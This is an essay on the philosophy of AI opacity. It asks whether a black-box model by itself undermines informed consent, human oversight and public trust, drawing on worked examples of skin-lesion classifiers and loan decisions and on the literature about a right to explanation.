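# Whether AI opacity by itself undermines informed consent, human oversight and public trust

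## What is AI opacity, and what would make it a problem by itself?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque to a person who cannot know why it produced its output. That person may be a patient whose mole a program has marked as suspicious, the doctor who receives the result, or the engineer who built the program. Many writers call such a system a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes opacity as a serious problem, especially in criminal justice, health care, finance and the allocation of scarce resources.

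It is less clear exactly what the problem is. *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?* observes that people generally agree that explainable AI is valuable but agree much less about why. Some opaque systems make mistakes or treat one group worse than another, but those faults would be objectionable in any system. It is harder to say what is wrong with an opaque system that does its job exactly as well as one that people can understand. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) asks the practical question of how explainable a system must be before anyone may use it.

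### Why a neural network resists explanation

Suppose a clinic wants to use photographs to decide which skin lesions need a biopsy. It could use a short scoring rule. In this invented example, a lesion gets two points if its halves do not match, and one point each for a ragged border, three or more colours, and a width above six millimetres. A lesion with three or more points gets a biopsy. A nurse can apply this rule in a few seconds. If a patient asks why she needs a biopsy, the nurse can tell her that her lesion scored three points because it is lopsided and has a ragged border. The nurse can also tell her that with a smooth border it would have scored two, too few for a biopsy.

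The clinic could instead use a neural network, a program that passes the numbers in a picture through layers of simple arithmetical units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the result. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers in past cases as closely as possible. Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the general design, the learning procedure and the training data, so they only partly determine how the finished system solves its problem.

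Each step in the network is simple. Suppose a unit has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and outputs 3*a* − 2*b* if that is positive and zero otherwise. When *a* and *b* are both 1, the output is 1, and raising *a* to 1.2 raises it to 1.6. When *b* is 2, the output is zero, and raising *a* from 1 to 1.2 doesn't change it. The effect of *a* therefore depends on *b*, whereas in the scoring rule a ragged border adds one point whatever else is true of the lesion.

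Anyone can keep track of this with two inputs. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels supplies 120,000 inputs, and connecting each of them to a first layer of only 100 units takes 12 million weights. AlexNet, a network for labelling photographs that is small by present standards, has over 60 million weights, according to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* Reading them at one per second without sleeping would take almost two years, and the reader would still not know why the network flagged a particular mole. According to Zednik, this is partly because networks often come to represent abstract features of their data that do not correspond to individual weights, so a complete list of weights is the wrong sort of information for most purposes.

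Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that neural networks are not black boxes, because engineers designed and built them and know their structure, their purpose and the mathematical function they are meant to approximate. They add that pendulums and databases also behave in ways people cannot predict, and they suspect that talk of mystery helps to sell AI. They are right that the mechanism is known, so it is wrong to treat a network as unknowable in every respect. But a doctor who knows that the network multiplies and adds still cannot tell a patient why it flagged her mole and passed her neighbour's. Opacity here means this inability to explain why a network produced a particular output.

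### Where opacity comes from

In 2016 Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources, and much later work starts from that list. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, restate it for medicine. The first source is secrecy, where an owner withholds information that it could disclose. A vendor that kept the four-line scoring rule as a trade secret would make it opaque to every patient, even though the rule is simple enough for a child to follow. The second is lack of technical skill. If the vendor published the rule as computer code, a patient who does not read code would still not understand it, though a programmer could explain it to her in a minute. The third is complexity, which remains a barrier even for experts with full access, because the mathematics of fitting a model in very many dimensions does not match the way people reason.

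These sources need different remedies, but critics of black boxes often conflate them. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) classifies opacity by whether it could be removed. "Accidental" opacity comes from secrecy, bad documentation or careless design, while "per se" opacity comes from the complexity of the model. The paper imagines a welfare agency whose algorithm rejects applicants without giving a reason. An audit finds unclear wording, missing documents and no route of appeal. The agency then gives specific grounds for each refusal, cites the rules and opens an appeal process, without simplifying the algorithm. Much of the public anger at algorithms may be about accidental opacity. Opacity from complexity is the harder problem, because complexity is all that distinguishes a neural network from a scoring rule that its owner has published and explained.

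Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity a little differently. In "shallow" opacity, the affected person does not know the reasons for a decision, but the institution could find them out, as when a bank merely tells a customer that the system has decided. In "standard" opacity, the experts do not know the reasons either. Müller adds "deep" opacity, in which even an ideal expert could not know what a system might do. The main example is data, since nobody can tell today what future methods will extract from a set of medical records, or what the records will reveal when combined with others. Analysts have repeatedly found ways to identify people in databases that the owners had thought safe to publish. Müller concludes that people cannot give informed consent to such uses of their data.

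That is a serious worry about consent, but it comes from holding data. A hospital that kept its patients' photographs would face it whether it sorted them with a neural network or a scoring rule. Deep opacity therefore does little to show what is wrong with an unreadable model in itself.

Types of opacity also differ in what experts cannot explain. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, use a distinction from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. A network has *inference opacity* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has *training opacity* when they cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data. Hatherley and colleagues attribute inference opacity to size, because a person cannot hold millions of weights in mind. Training opacity arises because learning procedures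 are sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order in which the cases arrive.

A system's inference can be transparent even when its training is opaque. For example, a procedure that learns from one case at a time might produce a five-line rule that anyone can apply but nobody can trace back to the patients who shaped it. A patient who asks "why me?" usually wants an explanation of inference, while an investigator who asks how a prejudice got into a system needs an explanation of training.

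### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose

Many philosophers work from a definition of opacity that was developed for computer simulations in science, before the present wave of AI. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) called a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t when X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. Humphreys did not define "epistemically relevant elements" precisely, but Zednik interprets them as the elements that X could cite to explain the result. A process is *essentially* opaque to X when X's own nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought most scientific computing was essentially opaque to human beings because it is too fast and too complex for any person or group to retrace.

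A system is therefore opaque only relative to a person, as Zednik stresses. Zednik's example is a program that estimates the risk of lending to an applicant. The bank teller needs to know what the input boxes mean and which number to pass on. The engineer who has to fix the program needs to know about its internal variables, and the regulator needs to know whether it complies with the laws on discrimination and data protection. A printout of weights might help the engineer but would be useless to the applicant. The person's purpose matters as much as who they are. Lim and colleagues count anything as relevant if it could make a difference to a medical practitioner's goals, such as meeting the patient's needs.

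Researchers disagree somewhat about how firm the barrier is. Zednik reads Humphreys' "impossible" as a practical limit set by time, money and computing power, which better tools could change. Lim and colleagues quote a stricter definition, under which no amount of extra resources would help. Even this stricter kind of opacity is relative to someone, in this case every human being.

Explaining what caused a decision also differs from justifying it. Müller points out that a customer who asks why a bank refused her a credit card wants not only the cause but a justification, a reason that would count in favour of the refusal. A full causal account of the bank's network might not give her one. And a doctor might justify relying on a network by citing its test results without being able to say what it responded to.

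### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Developers can reduce complexity opacity in two broad ways. They can build an interpretable model, one simple enough that people can follow how it turns inputs into outputs. The scoring rule is an example, and studying it is enough to explain any of its results. Or they can keep the complex model and add a post hoc explanation, an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards. This account may not match what the model did.

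Hatherley and colleagues describe several kinds of post hoc method. A saliency map lays colours over the photograph to show which areas most influenced the output. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) assigns each feature of the case a share of the difference between this output and the average one. If the network gives the average lesion a 10% chance of being malignant and this lesion 70%, the shares add up to 60 percentage points. Other methods fit a simple equation that approximates the network's output for cases similar to this one.

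Lim and colleagues call an explanation "high-fidelity" when it closely tracks how the original model reached its result, and they count a complex model as transparent only if it comes with such an explanation. Researchers disagree about whether such explanations exist for the models worth using. Hatherley and colleagues quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that an explanation that matched the model completely would *be* the model, and nobody would need the original. They answer that an approximation can still be useful, as human experts' accounts of their own judgments often are. Either way, a neural network with a heat map attached differs from a readable rule, and findings about one do not carry over to the other.

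### Consent, oversight and trust

Critics say that opacity damages informed consent, human oversight and public trust. Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily after hearing and understanding what matters to the choice. Human oversight is a person's ability to notice when a system is wrong or unsuitable and to change the result or stop the system.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system or institution and accept the risk that it fails them. Trustworthiness is whether the system or institution deserves that trust. The two often differ, since a persuasive vendor can win trust for a poor classifier and people can be suspicious of a good one. Some philosophers use "trust" to mean a moral relation between people that involves more than reliance. In discussing AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, *Of Opaque Oracles* uses this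 distinction to argue that scientists can rely on an opaque system without needing to trust it in the moral sense.

### Two classifiers

The effect of opacity alone is easiest to see by comparing two skin-lesion classifiers that are otherwise alike. One is a readable scoring rule, and the other is a neural network whose developers cannot explain its outputs. Both miss the same share of cancers and raise the same share of false alarms among patients of every age, sex and skin tone, and neither has a secretive owner. A patient is about to have a mole checked at a clinic that uses the network. What, if anything, does she lose because the network is opaque?

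The two classifiers in the example fail equally often and on the same kinds of patients, but they may fail on different individuals. If they agreed about every possible lesion, the clinic could explain each of the network's outputs by pointing to the rule.

Real models seldom differ only in readability. Hatherley and colleagues note that transparent models have struggled to match the accuracy of black boxes in some complex tasks, so a clinic that insists on a readable model may miss more cancers. Whether readability is worth that loss depends partly on how much it matters when accuracy is equal, and comparing the two classifiers is a way to assess this.

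### What "by itself" could mean

Suppose the network correctly classifies the patient's mole as harmless. Someone who still thinks that opacity is a problem could make three different claims, each of which needs different evidence.

**Opacity is wrong in itself.** On this view, the clinic has wronged the patient simply by assessing her body with a system that nobody can explain, even if she agreed to it, a doctor supervised it and the result was correct. No experiment on error rates could establish this, because the example already assumes equal error rates. Support would have to come from moral argument, perhaps based on a moral right to an explanation, together with cases that still seem wrong after every other harm is removed.

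Surveys are limited evidence that opacity is a problem by itself, because people who say they dislike the network may simply expect an unreadable system to make more mistakes. A useful survey would have to convince them that it makes no more mistakes than a readable one. Anyone who objects to opacity itself would also have to explain why the objection doesn't apply to human doctors, who cannot always say how they recognised a melanoma. Müller leaves open how far the demand for explanation should go, because people are not very good at explaining themselves either. Herrera and Calderón hold that opacity is not inherently unethical.

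**Opacity removes something that a practice needs.** The critic's complaint is that the patient's consent was not valid, or that the doctor was not really overseeing anything, because each of them needed an understanding that the network could not supply. This complaint can hold even if nothing is wrong with the network's output or with opacity in the abstract. For consent, the evidence is mainly an argument about what a patient must understand for her consent to be valid, supported by studies of what patients want to know. Experiments can provide much more of the evidence for oversight. Researchers can give doctors the two classifiers and count how many wrong and how many correct outputs they override with each. In both cases the critic must also show that nothing else, such as thorough testing or a right of appeal, could replace the missing understanding.

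Lim and colleagues make an argument of this type with an example in which a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, finds a genetic disposition to a disease that she had overlooked, and changes her mind. An opaque model could have made the same recommendation, but she would have had to accept or reject it without learning anything about the patient. So two classifiers that perform equally well alone might not perform equally well when a doctor uses them. Lim and colleagues treat this as a reason to prefer transparent models, but a reason that gains in accuracy could outweigh.

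**Opacity makes other harms likelier or harder to find.** This is the most modest claim, and strictly it does not make opacity a problem by itself. Müller (2020), for example, wrote in the survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that opacity exacerbates bias. Suppose the training photographs came from a hospital where doctors drew a pen mark beside any lesion that worried them, and the network learned to treat pen marks as a sign of cancer. Its error rates at that hospital might equal those of the scoring rule, but in a clinic where staff mark every lesion, it would raise frequent false alarms. Anyone who reads the scoring rule can see that it does not use pen marks, while with the network somebody has to think of testing for them.

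Evidence for this claim would come from records of how many defects are found in opaque systems and in readable ones of similar quality, how late they are found, and how many patients the systems had been used on by then. It would also matter how well testing alone finds defects. Lim and colleagues hold that worries about risk, reliability and fairness can in principle be answered without looking inside a system, by comparing a large enough set of its outputs with existing data. They hold that good test results cannot resolve worries about accountability, legitimacy and consent, because these concern black boxes as such, though other writers dispute those worries too.

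The example of the two classifiers excludes this last kind of harm because it stipulates that their errors match. In a real clinic, someone has to establish that the network is as good as the rule for that clinic's patients and camera. The pen-mark case shows how an unreadable model can make that harder.

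## Is it wrong to be judged by a system that nobody can explain?

A patient who dislikes a clinic's software can often go to another clinic, but people have much less choice about the systems that help decide whether they keep a job, get a loan, receive benefits or wait for trial in jail. For example, as part of an effort to improve its schools that began in 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that scored teachers and helped officials decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

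In *The right to explanation*, Vredenburgh takes this case from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil and argues that people in the teachers' position have a moral right to an explanation, regardless of their legal rights. But the case cannot show whether opacity is wrong by itself, because IMPACT's model was secret as well as complex, and its scores may have been mistaken.

The comparison of the two skin-lesion classifiers avoids this difficulty, and it works just as well for a bank. Suppose a bank could decide on loans with either a published scoring rule or a neural network whose outputs nobody can explain. As at the clinic, the two are equally accurate and neither is secret. The rule gives an applicant one point for two years in the same job, one for a year without a missed payment and one for debts below a third of her income, and the bank lends to anyone with at least two points. One applicant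 has been in the same job for two years, but has heavy debts and recently missed a payment. With the rule, the bank turns her down and tells her that she will qualify once she has reduced her debts below a third of her income or gone a year without missing a payment. With the network, the bank also turns her down, but can tell her only that her score was too low.

### Speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. Such limits burden other people, so a proposed right has to pass three tests. It must protect a weighty and widely shared interest that is under threat. It must be necessary, meaning that it protects this interest better than the alternatives would. And the burden it imposes must be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it.

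Vredenburgh calls the interest at stake "informed self-advocacy" and divides it into three abilities. *Representation* is the ability to make one's interests and values count when an institution sets its rules. *Agency* is the ability to learn the rules and act on them, as when a student takes the courses a profession requires. *Accountability* is the ability to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. Agency depends partly on accountability, because it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for a job if a clerical error could permanently end one's chances of getting it.

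Josef K., the main character of Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, has none of these abilities. The police officers who arrest him on his thirtieth birthday cannot tell him the charge. He never learns the court's rules, and the authorities execute him on the eve of his thirty-first birthday. He has no say in the rules, cannot take care to obey them, and cannot show that he is innocent. Vredenburgh's argument applies to his case even though no computer is involved, because it covers opaque offices as well as opaque algorithms.

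But Vredenburgh limits the argument to hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid, including private firms that control goods such as work and credit. People at the top of a hierarchy can impose duties and penalties on those below, and they often know little about the lives they affect. A state may punish people only if they had a chance to obey, and a competition for scarce jobs is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to find out what it takes to win. These are strong reasons to think the interest is important. IMPACT threatened it directly, because a teacher who didn't know how the model worked could neither teach in a way that would raise her score nor show that the score was wrong.

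The test of necessity is harder to pass, as one of Vredenburgh's own cases shows. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, complained of discrimination to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. No employer had explained anything to Behm, so a piece of evidence seems to have been enough for his father to bring the complaint.

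Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father and would not have understood what the evidence showed. An applicant who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score probably does not know that the employer was using the score to measure trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful measure of it. To object, she needs to know why the employer thought the score was relevant.

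This reply is only partly convincing. Behm had a lawyer and the others do not, so free legal help might do more for them than an explanation would. But even a good lawyer would want to know the employer's reasons. Vredenburgh asks for both explanations and free help, and says institutions should provide experts and advocates, much as welfare agencies assign caseworkers.

### What the institution would have to explain

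Vredenburgh uses the test of cost to decide what kind of explanation people should get. A detailed account of a complex decision would be useless to most people, and giving each of them a personal account would be very expensive. Vredenburgh therefore settles for two kinds of "rule-based" explanation. A *normative* explanation states the relevant rules and the main reasons for them, which helps people comment on the rules or contest a decision. A *causal* explanation tells people what they would generally have to do to get the result they want.

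People can contest a system's decision without knowing everything that happened inside it. Australia's government, for example, used an algorithm to detect people who had claimed too much in benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight. A seasonal worker who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the rest of the year would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had rightly claimed support. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without learning how the system had handled their own files.

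This shows how useful a general explanation can be, but the algorithm was doing simple division, so no complexity opacity remained once people knew the method. For a neural network, Vredenburgh suggests that developers build a simpler model with explicit rules and test whether its outputs match the network's on new cases. The institution could then keep using the network to make decisions and use the simpler model to explain them. If the two agreed on 95 of every 100 loan applicants, the other five would get an explanation that implied the opposite of the bank's decision. Vredenburgh accepts that a simplified model can create an illusion of understanding, and that some systems may allow only very abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations.

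In those cases, the answer depends on what the institution distributes. If it distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would forbid an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to understand how to comply. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, as long as it leaves competitors on a roughly equal footing. The right therefore prohibits some opaque models but permits many others.

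When the bank uses the network, the applicant loses a means of getting a loan or challenging a refusal. She doesn't know, for example, whether to pay off her debts or wait a year. Vredenburgh doesn't claim that an unexplained decision would wrong the applicant if she had no use for the explanation.

### Planning a life around unknown criteria

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) separates this loss from bias, error and bad faith more clearly than the IMPACT case does. Vaassen imagines that everyone who wants a government job must fill in a questionnaire for a system called GOV-1. Careful study has shown that no team of people and no other algorithm would choose better candidates. Applicants can ask for a second decision made without AI, the government takes responsibility for mistakes, and the public trusts the system. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student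 who wants a government career cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or an international exchange, or whether she was right to give up her role in the student union for an extra mathematics course.

Vaassen thinks this undermines her autonomy, her ability to shape her life according to her own goals. The argument rests on a causal definition of opacity. A factor explains an outcome if changing it while leaving the other causes alone would change the outcome or its probability. A system is opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp such explanations. On this definition, someone facing an opaque system necessarily lacks knowledge of how to influence it. Neither fixing the system's errors and biases nor adding a right of appeal gives her that knowledge.

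The example isolates opacity, but it also shows that little of the system needs to become readable. The student would gain nothing from hearing that her application had activated one numbered node and inhibited another. She needs to know which changes in her answers would reliably change the result, and researchers might find this out by varying the inputs and recording the outputs, without examining the model's internals. Vaassen is cautious about such methods because the patterns they find may be correlations rather than causes. The methods also tend to report the smallest change that would have altered the decision, and what counts as small depends on the person, since some families can move house more easily than they can raise their income.

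Some decisions are also impossible to plan for. The patient at the skin clinic cannot make her mole more symmetrical before the appointment, so an explanation of the network would not help her change its output. Vaassen's argument is strong for jobs, education and credit, where people have years to prepare, but has little force for a diagnosis. Vaassen also says that the argument shows only the instrumental value of transparency.

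Publishing the criteria can also cause problems. If students learned that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, many would join for that reason alone, and membership would become a worse sign of the skills the government wants. If it favoured graduates of expensive private universities, rich families would gain most from knowing.

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone else can check it. In "open-ended" decisions, where people have to discover the right criteria as they go, these two requirements conflict with accuracy. For example, if a company choosing a research director had to give every candidate reasons that an outsider could check, it would tend to rely on years of experience and numbers of patents, and might pass over the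 best candidate because her record was unusual. Cordasco and Véliz find this trade-off in human decisions and a similar one in AI systems. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to "thick" explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require one in particular cases.

The objection is strongest where nobody can write down the criteria in advance. It is weaker for a benefits office that applies a statute, because the legislature has already laid down who qualifies. It does not apply to the bank in the example, where the readable rule is assumed to be as accurate as the network, so the applicant's interest in planning is a good reason to choose the rule. If the rule led to more mistakes, the bank would have to weigh her interest against those of the people it misjudged.

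Vredenburgh can answer that rule-based explanations give little detail and so leave the institution free to use complex judgment. But the less detail an explanation gives, the less a person can rely on it when she plans. She may spend two years earning a qualification that turns out not to matter in her case.

### Power that the public cannot check

*Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022) argues that the rest of the community also has a complaint, and a stronger one than the person whom the institution judged. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. Those who hold power must use it for good ends, but they must also follow proper procedures (which Lazar calls legitimacy) and have a right to hold it (authority). Lazar traces authority to the consent of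 the governed, usually given through democratic processes. Both legitimacy and authority depend on publicity, which means that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether the powerful meet these standards.

Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them directly, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter but cannot prove her appointment. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority, even though it meant to.

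Of the arguments in this debate, Lazar's comes closest to showing that opacity is wrong in itself. Lazar treats publicity as part of what makes power legitimate, so a welfare agency that nobody could check would lack legitimacy even if it decided every case correctly. Lazar also describes a man who bases all his choices on his horoscope and happens to do well. This man directs his own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Lazar argues that a community likewise governs itself less when it relies on models that even scientists cannot really understand.

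But an agency could publish or test much of what Lazar wants the public to know without being able to explain a single output. Lazar wants the public to know the rules that officials meant the system to apply, the data that developers trained it on, the chain of people who approved its use, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether a tiny change in someone's details would reverse the outcome. Lazar also allows explanations of whole systems in place of explanations of individual decisions, and allows representatives to receive them in confidence when publication would help people cheat. An agency might therefore satisfy the requirement even if an applicant was refused benefits and never learned why.

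Officials will find it harder to supply the network's own grounds for its outputs. Lazar wants them to show that a system responds to features that matter to the decision and, where they can, how much each feature contributed. A defender of the network could reply that public reasons for *adopting* a system are enough. The agency might publish its test results, the alternatives it rejected and its appeal procedure, and ask the legislature to vote. Lazar objects that justifying a decision does not show how officials reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. This is a good objection to an agency that only defends its results, but a weaker one to an agency that has disclosed everything anyone knows about the system and its adoption.

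Lazar also considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most people would choose the treatment that works better even if nobody understood how it worked. Lazar answers that medicine is unusual because researchers can check a treatment in randomised trials, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. Predictions about crime or debt are often much harder to check, and the institutions using them may have interests that conflict with those of the people they judge. An opaque classifier is therefore easier to accept in a well-run clinic than in a welfare office.

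### Explanations as a condition of trust

Kim and Routledge argue in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* that a person can consent to a company's use of her data only if the company tells her what it will do with the data. A company that uses machine learning often cannot say in advance which data will matter or what the system will infer from them, and the system may change as new data arrive. Kim and Routledge conclude that her consent is incomplete when she gives it, and that the company has to complete it by assuring her that it will answer for what happens later. A readiness to explain is evidence that the company means to do so.

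Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. People whom the system has harmed or wronged have a right to a *remedial* explanation. They give the example of a married couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. The husband received a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. When the couple complained, a representative blamed the algorithm. Without a proper account, such a customer cannot tell who should put the problem right, and Kim and Routledge add that a genuine apology includes an explanation. People who have suffered no harm have a right to an *updating* explanation of how the company has used their data, so that they can decide whether to keep trusting it.

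For simple models, Kim and Routledge show exactly what an explanation could contain. Suppose a bank calculates a score by multiplying each fact about an applicant by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here each *x* measures how far the applicant is above or below average, and each *b* is its weight. A *generic* explanation lists the largest weights. A *specific* explanation lists the largest products of *b* and *x* for one person. For example, suppose income has a weight of 2 and length of credit history a weight of 0.8. An applicant who is 0.1 units below average on income and 2.5 units below average on credit history loses 0.2 points for income and 2 points for credit history. Her specific explanation would therefore list credit history first, even though income has the larger weight. No such list is available for a neural network, because the effect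 of each input depends on the others. Kim and Routledge acknowledge this and leave open what a good explanation of a network would be.

Kim and Routledge's argument supports a duty to keep people informed, but most of it concerns unpredictable uses of data. A bank that scored its customers with the readable rule and later passed their records to an advertiser would also owe them an update. If it instead used a network it had tested and then left unchanged, it could tell them exactly where their data had gone. Remedial explanations give more reason to worry about complexity opacity, since the bank could not tell a wrongly refused applicant what caused the network's error. It might still be able to tell her that it had never tested the network on people with careers like hers. That would explain the bank's fault, and Kim and Routledge say that a victim needs the sort of explanation a wrongdoer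 owes her, which need not be scientific.

The argument also depends on consent. Kim and Routledge grant that a right to explanation loses much of its basis when an institution may justifiably act without consent. A defendant does not consent to the system that helps a judge decide on bail, so his claim to an explanation needs another basis, such as Vredenburgh's or Lazar's argument.

### Is a right to explanation the right remedy?

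Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject most versions of a right to an explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the reasons that citizens owe each other in public life, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that in most cases the right is superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.

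The loan example shows how each of these could be true. If a loan officer reconsiders every refusal from scratch, the applicant can get a mistake corrected without knowing why the network made it. If nobody can explain the network's outputs, the bank can't honour a right to an explanation. And if the network disadvantages women, an auditor with thousands of records is much more likely to notice than a woman who has only an explanation of her own refusal.

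*Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), an article on European data law, supports the last of these points from experience. It observes that a right to explanation leaves individuals with the main burden of challenging bad decisions. Very few people have ever used their existing right to request the data an organisation holds on them, and the article expects that even fewer will ask for explanations and that the remedy will often come too late for those who do.

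These are good reasons not to rely on explanations to find errors and bias, but they are less persuasive against Vaassen's example. An audit can establish that GOV-1 is fair, and an appeal can reverse a bad decision, but neither helps a nineteen-year-old decide what to study. Such cases need not be rare, since every prospective applicant would be in the same position. How much the lack of an explanation matters depends on how many other routes an applicant has. Vredenburgh notes that if lenders use several different scoring models, a personal explanation of any one of them becomes less important, and that creating more routes to a good job is sometimes better than giving people more advice on the only one.

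Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people are better served by "algorithmic justifiability" than by explanation. They define it as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. The bank might show the applicant that people with her debts and income usually fail to repay, whether or not the network relied on those facts. They hold that this does at least as much for fair procedure as transparency does, and more to help people avoid bad outcomes. It would give the applicant something to work on. But if the network had actually responded to her postcode, the justification could still be sound, and she would have no reason to suspect that her neighbourhood had counted against her.

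### Human minds are opaque too

People accept decisions from judges, managers and committees without knowing what happens in their brains. Vaassen reports that Zerilli and colleagues made this point in 2019 and warned against holding AI to a higher standard. A hiring committee might tell a candidate that her references were unconvincing, and nobody expects it to describe its members' brain activity as well. Vaassen also cites a 2021 paper in which Günther and Kasirzadeh argued that a double standard would be justified.

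The comparison is most damaging to the claim that opacity is wrong in itself. Vaassen attributes a view of this kind to *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, which defends the intrinsic value of transparency. If a bank wronged an applicant merely by using a process that nobody could fully explain, it would also wrong her by leaving the decision to an experienced loan officer who relies on good instincts. Few people would accept that. Someone who did would be consistent, but would have to object to most human judgment as well as to neural networks.

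The comparison weakens the other arguments much less, because they apply the same standards to people. Vredenburgh's main example is a human court. Vaassen points out that a committee can be opaque in the same way as GOV-1, for instance if its members unconsciously mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names. Lazar replies directly to the objection that human officials can state which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and who authorised them without analysing their private motives, and that institutions using AI can answer the same questions. Karlan and Kugelberg object to a different inconsistency, arguing that advocates of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in other areas of science policy, and that this difference is unwarranted.

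A loan officer still differs from a network in ways that could matter. Her stated reasons may be rationalisations, but other people can hold her to them. If she says that she refused an applicant because of heavy debts, the applicant's lawyer can ask why she approved a neighbour with heavier ones, and she has to change her decision or find a better reason. A post hoc explanation of a network's decision does not constrain the network in this way. Scale also matters. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm that informs decisions about detention before trial in many American jurisdictions. An engineering choice at one company can affect all of them, whereas an eccentric judge affects only the people who come before her.

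An institution might use the network and still keep the officer accountable. Buijsman argues that institutions should avoid applications in which AI largely replaces human decision-making and people merely check its outputs. Opaque systems may have other roles, even in high-risk decisions, so long as someone can explain the decision itself. The bank could use its network to pick out applications that need a closer look, and an officer could decide each one on grounds she can state and defend. The applicant would learn why the bank refused her, though nobody could tell her why the network had picked out her file.

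## Does valid consent require knowing how the AI reached its answer?

Suppose the network at the skin clinic flags a patient's mole, and her doctor wants to cut it out for a biopsy. The doctor needs her consent, which has to be competent, voluntary and informed. According to *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare*, informed consent requires her to understand the benefits, risks and alternatives.

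The network's opacity could undermine her consent only by leaving her short of information or understanding, since it doesn't make her less competent or put pressure on her. Her doctor can tell her that the biopsy will leave a scar and might cause an infection, that an untreated melanoma could kill her, and how many of the lesions the network flags turn out to be cancerous. The doctor cannot tell her why the network flagged this one.

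### What the law makes doctors disclose

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether American law would require a doctor to tell the patient about the AI at all. Courts in about half the states use a professional standard, stated by the Kansas Supreme Court in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), under which a doctor must disclose what a reasonable practitioner would disclose in similar circumstances. Courts in the other states ask what would matter to a reasonable patient. The leading case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a doctor had not warned a young man that back surgery might paralyse him. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to give it weight in deciding whether to have the treatment.

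Few doctors used such systems when Cohen was writing, so there was no professional custom to appeal to, and Cohen uses comparisons instead. A doctor's advice draws on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and the last thirty patients she saw. The law doesn't require her to list these influences, and most patients would find it odd if she did. If the network is another such influence, neither standard requires her to mention it.

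Suppose a doctor chose a treatment by consulting astrology or a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. Any reasonable patient would want to know. Cohen replies that the doctor not only cannot explain the toy's answers but also has no reason to think they are right. Doctors who recommend aspirin do not tell patients if they do not know how it works. They also rarely know the details of a drug's trials, and rely on the Food and Drug Administration's approval. A network with similar evidence behind it is more like aspirin than like the toy. On this reasoning, a doctor should tell the patient if there is no good evidence that the network works, but need not tell her that nobody can explain it.

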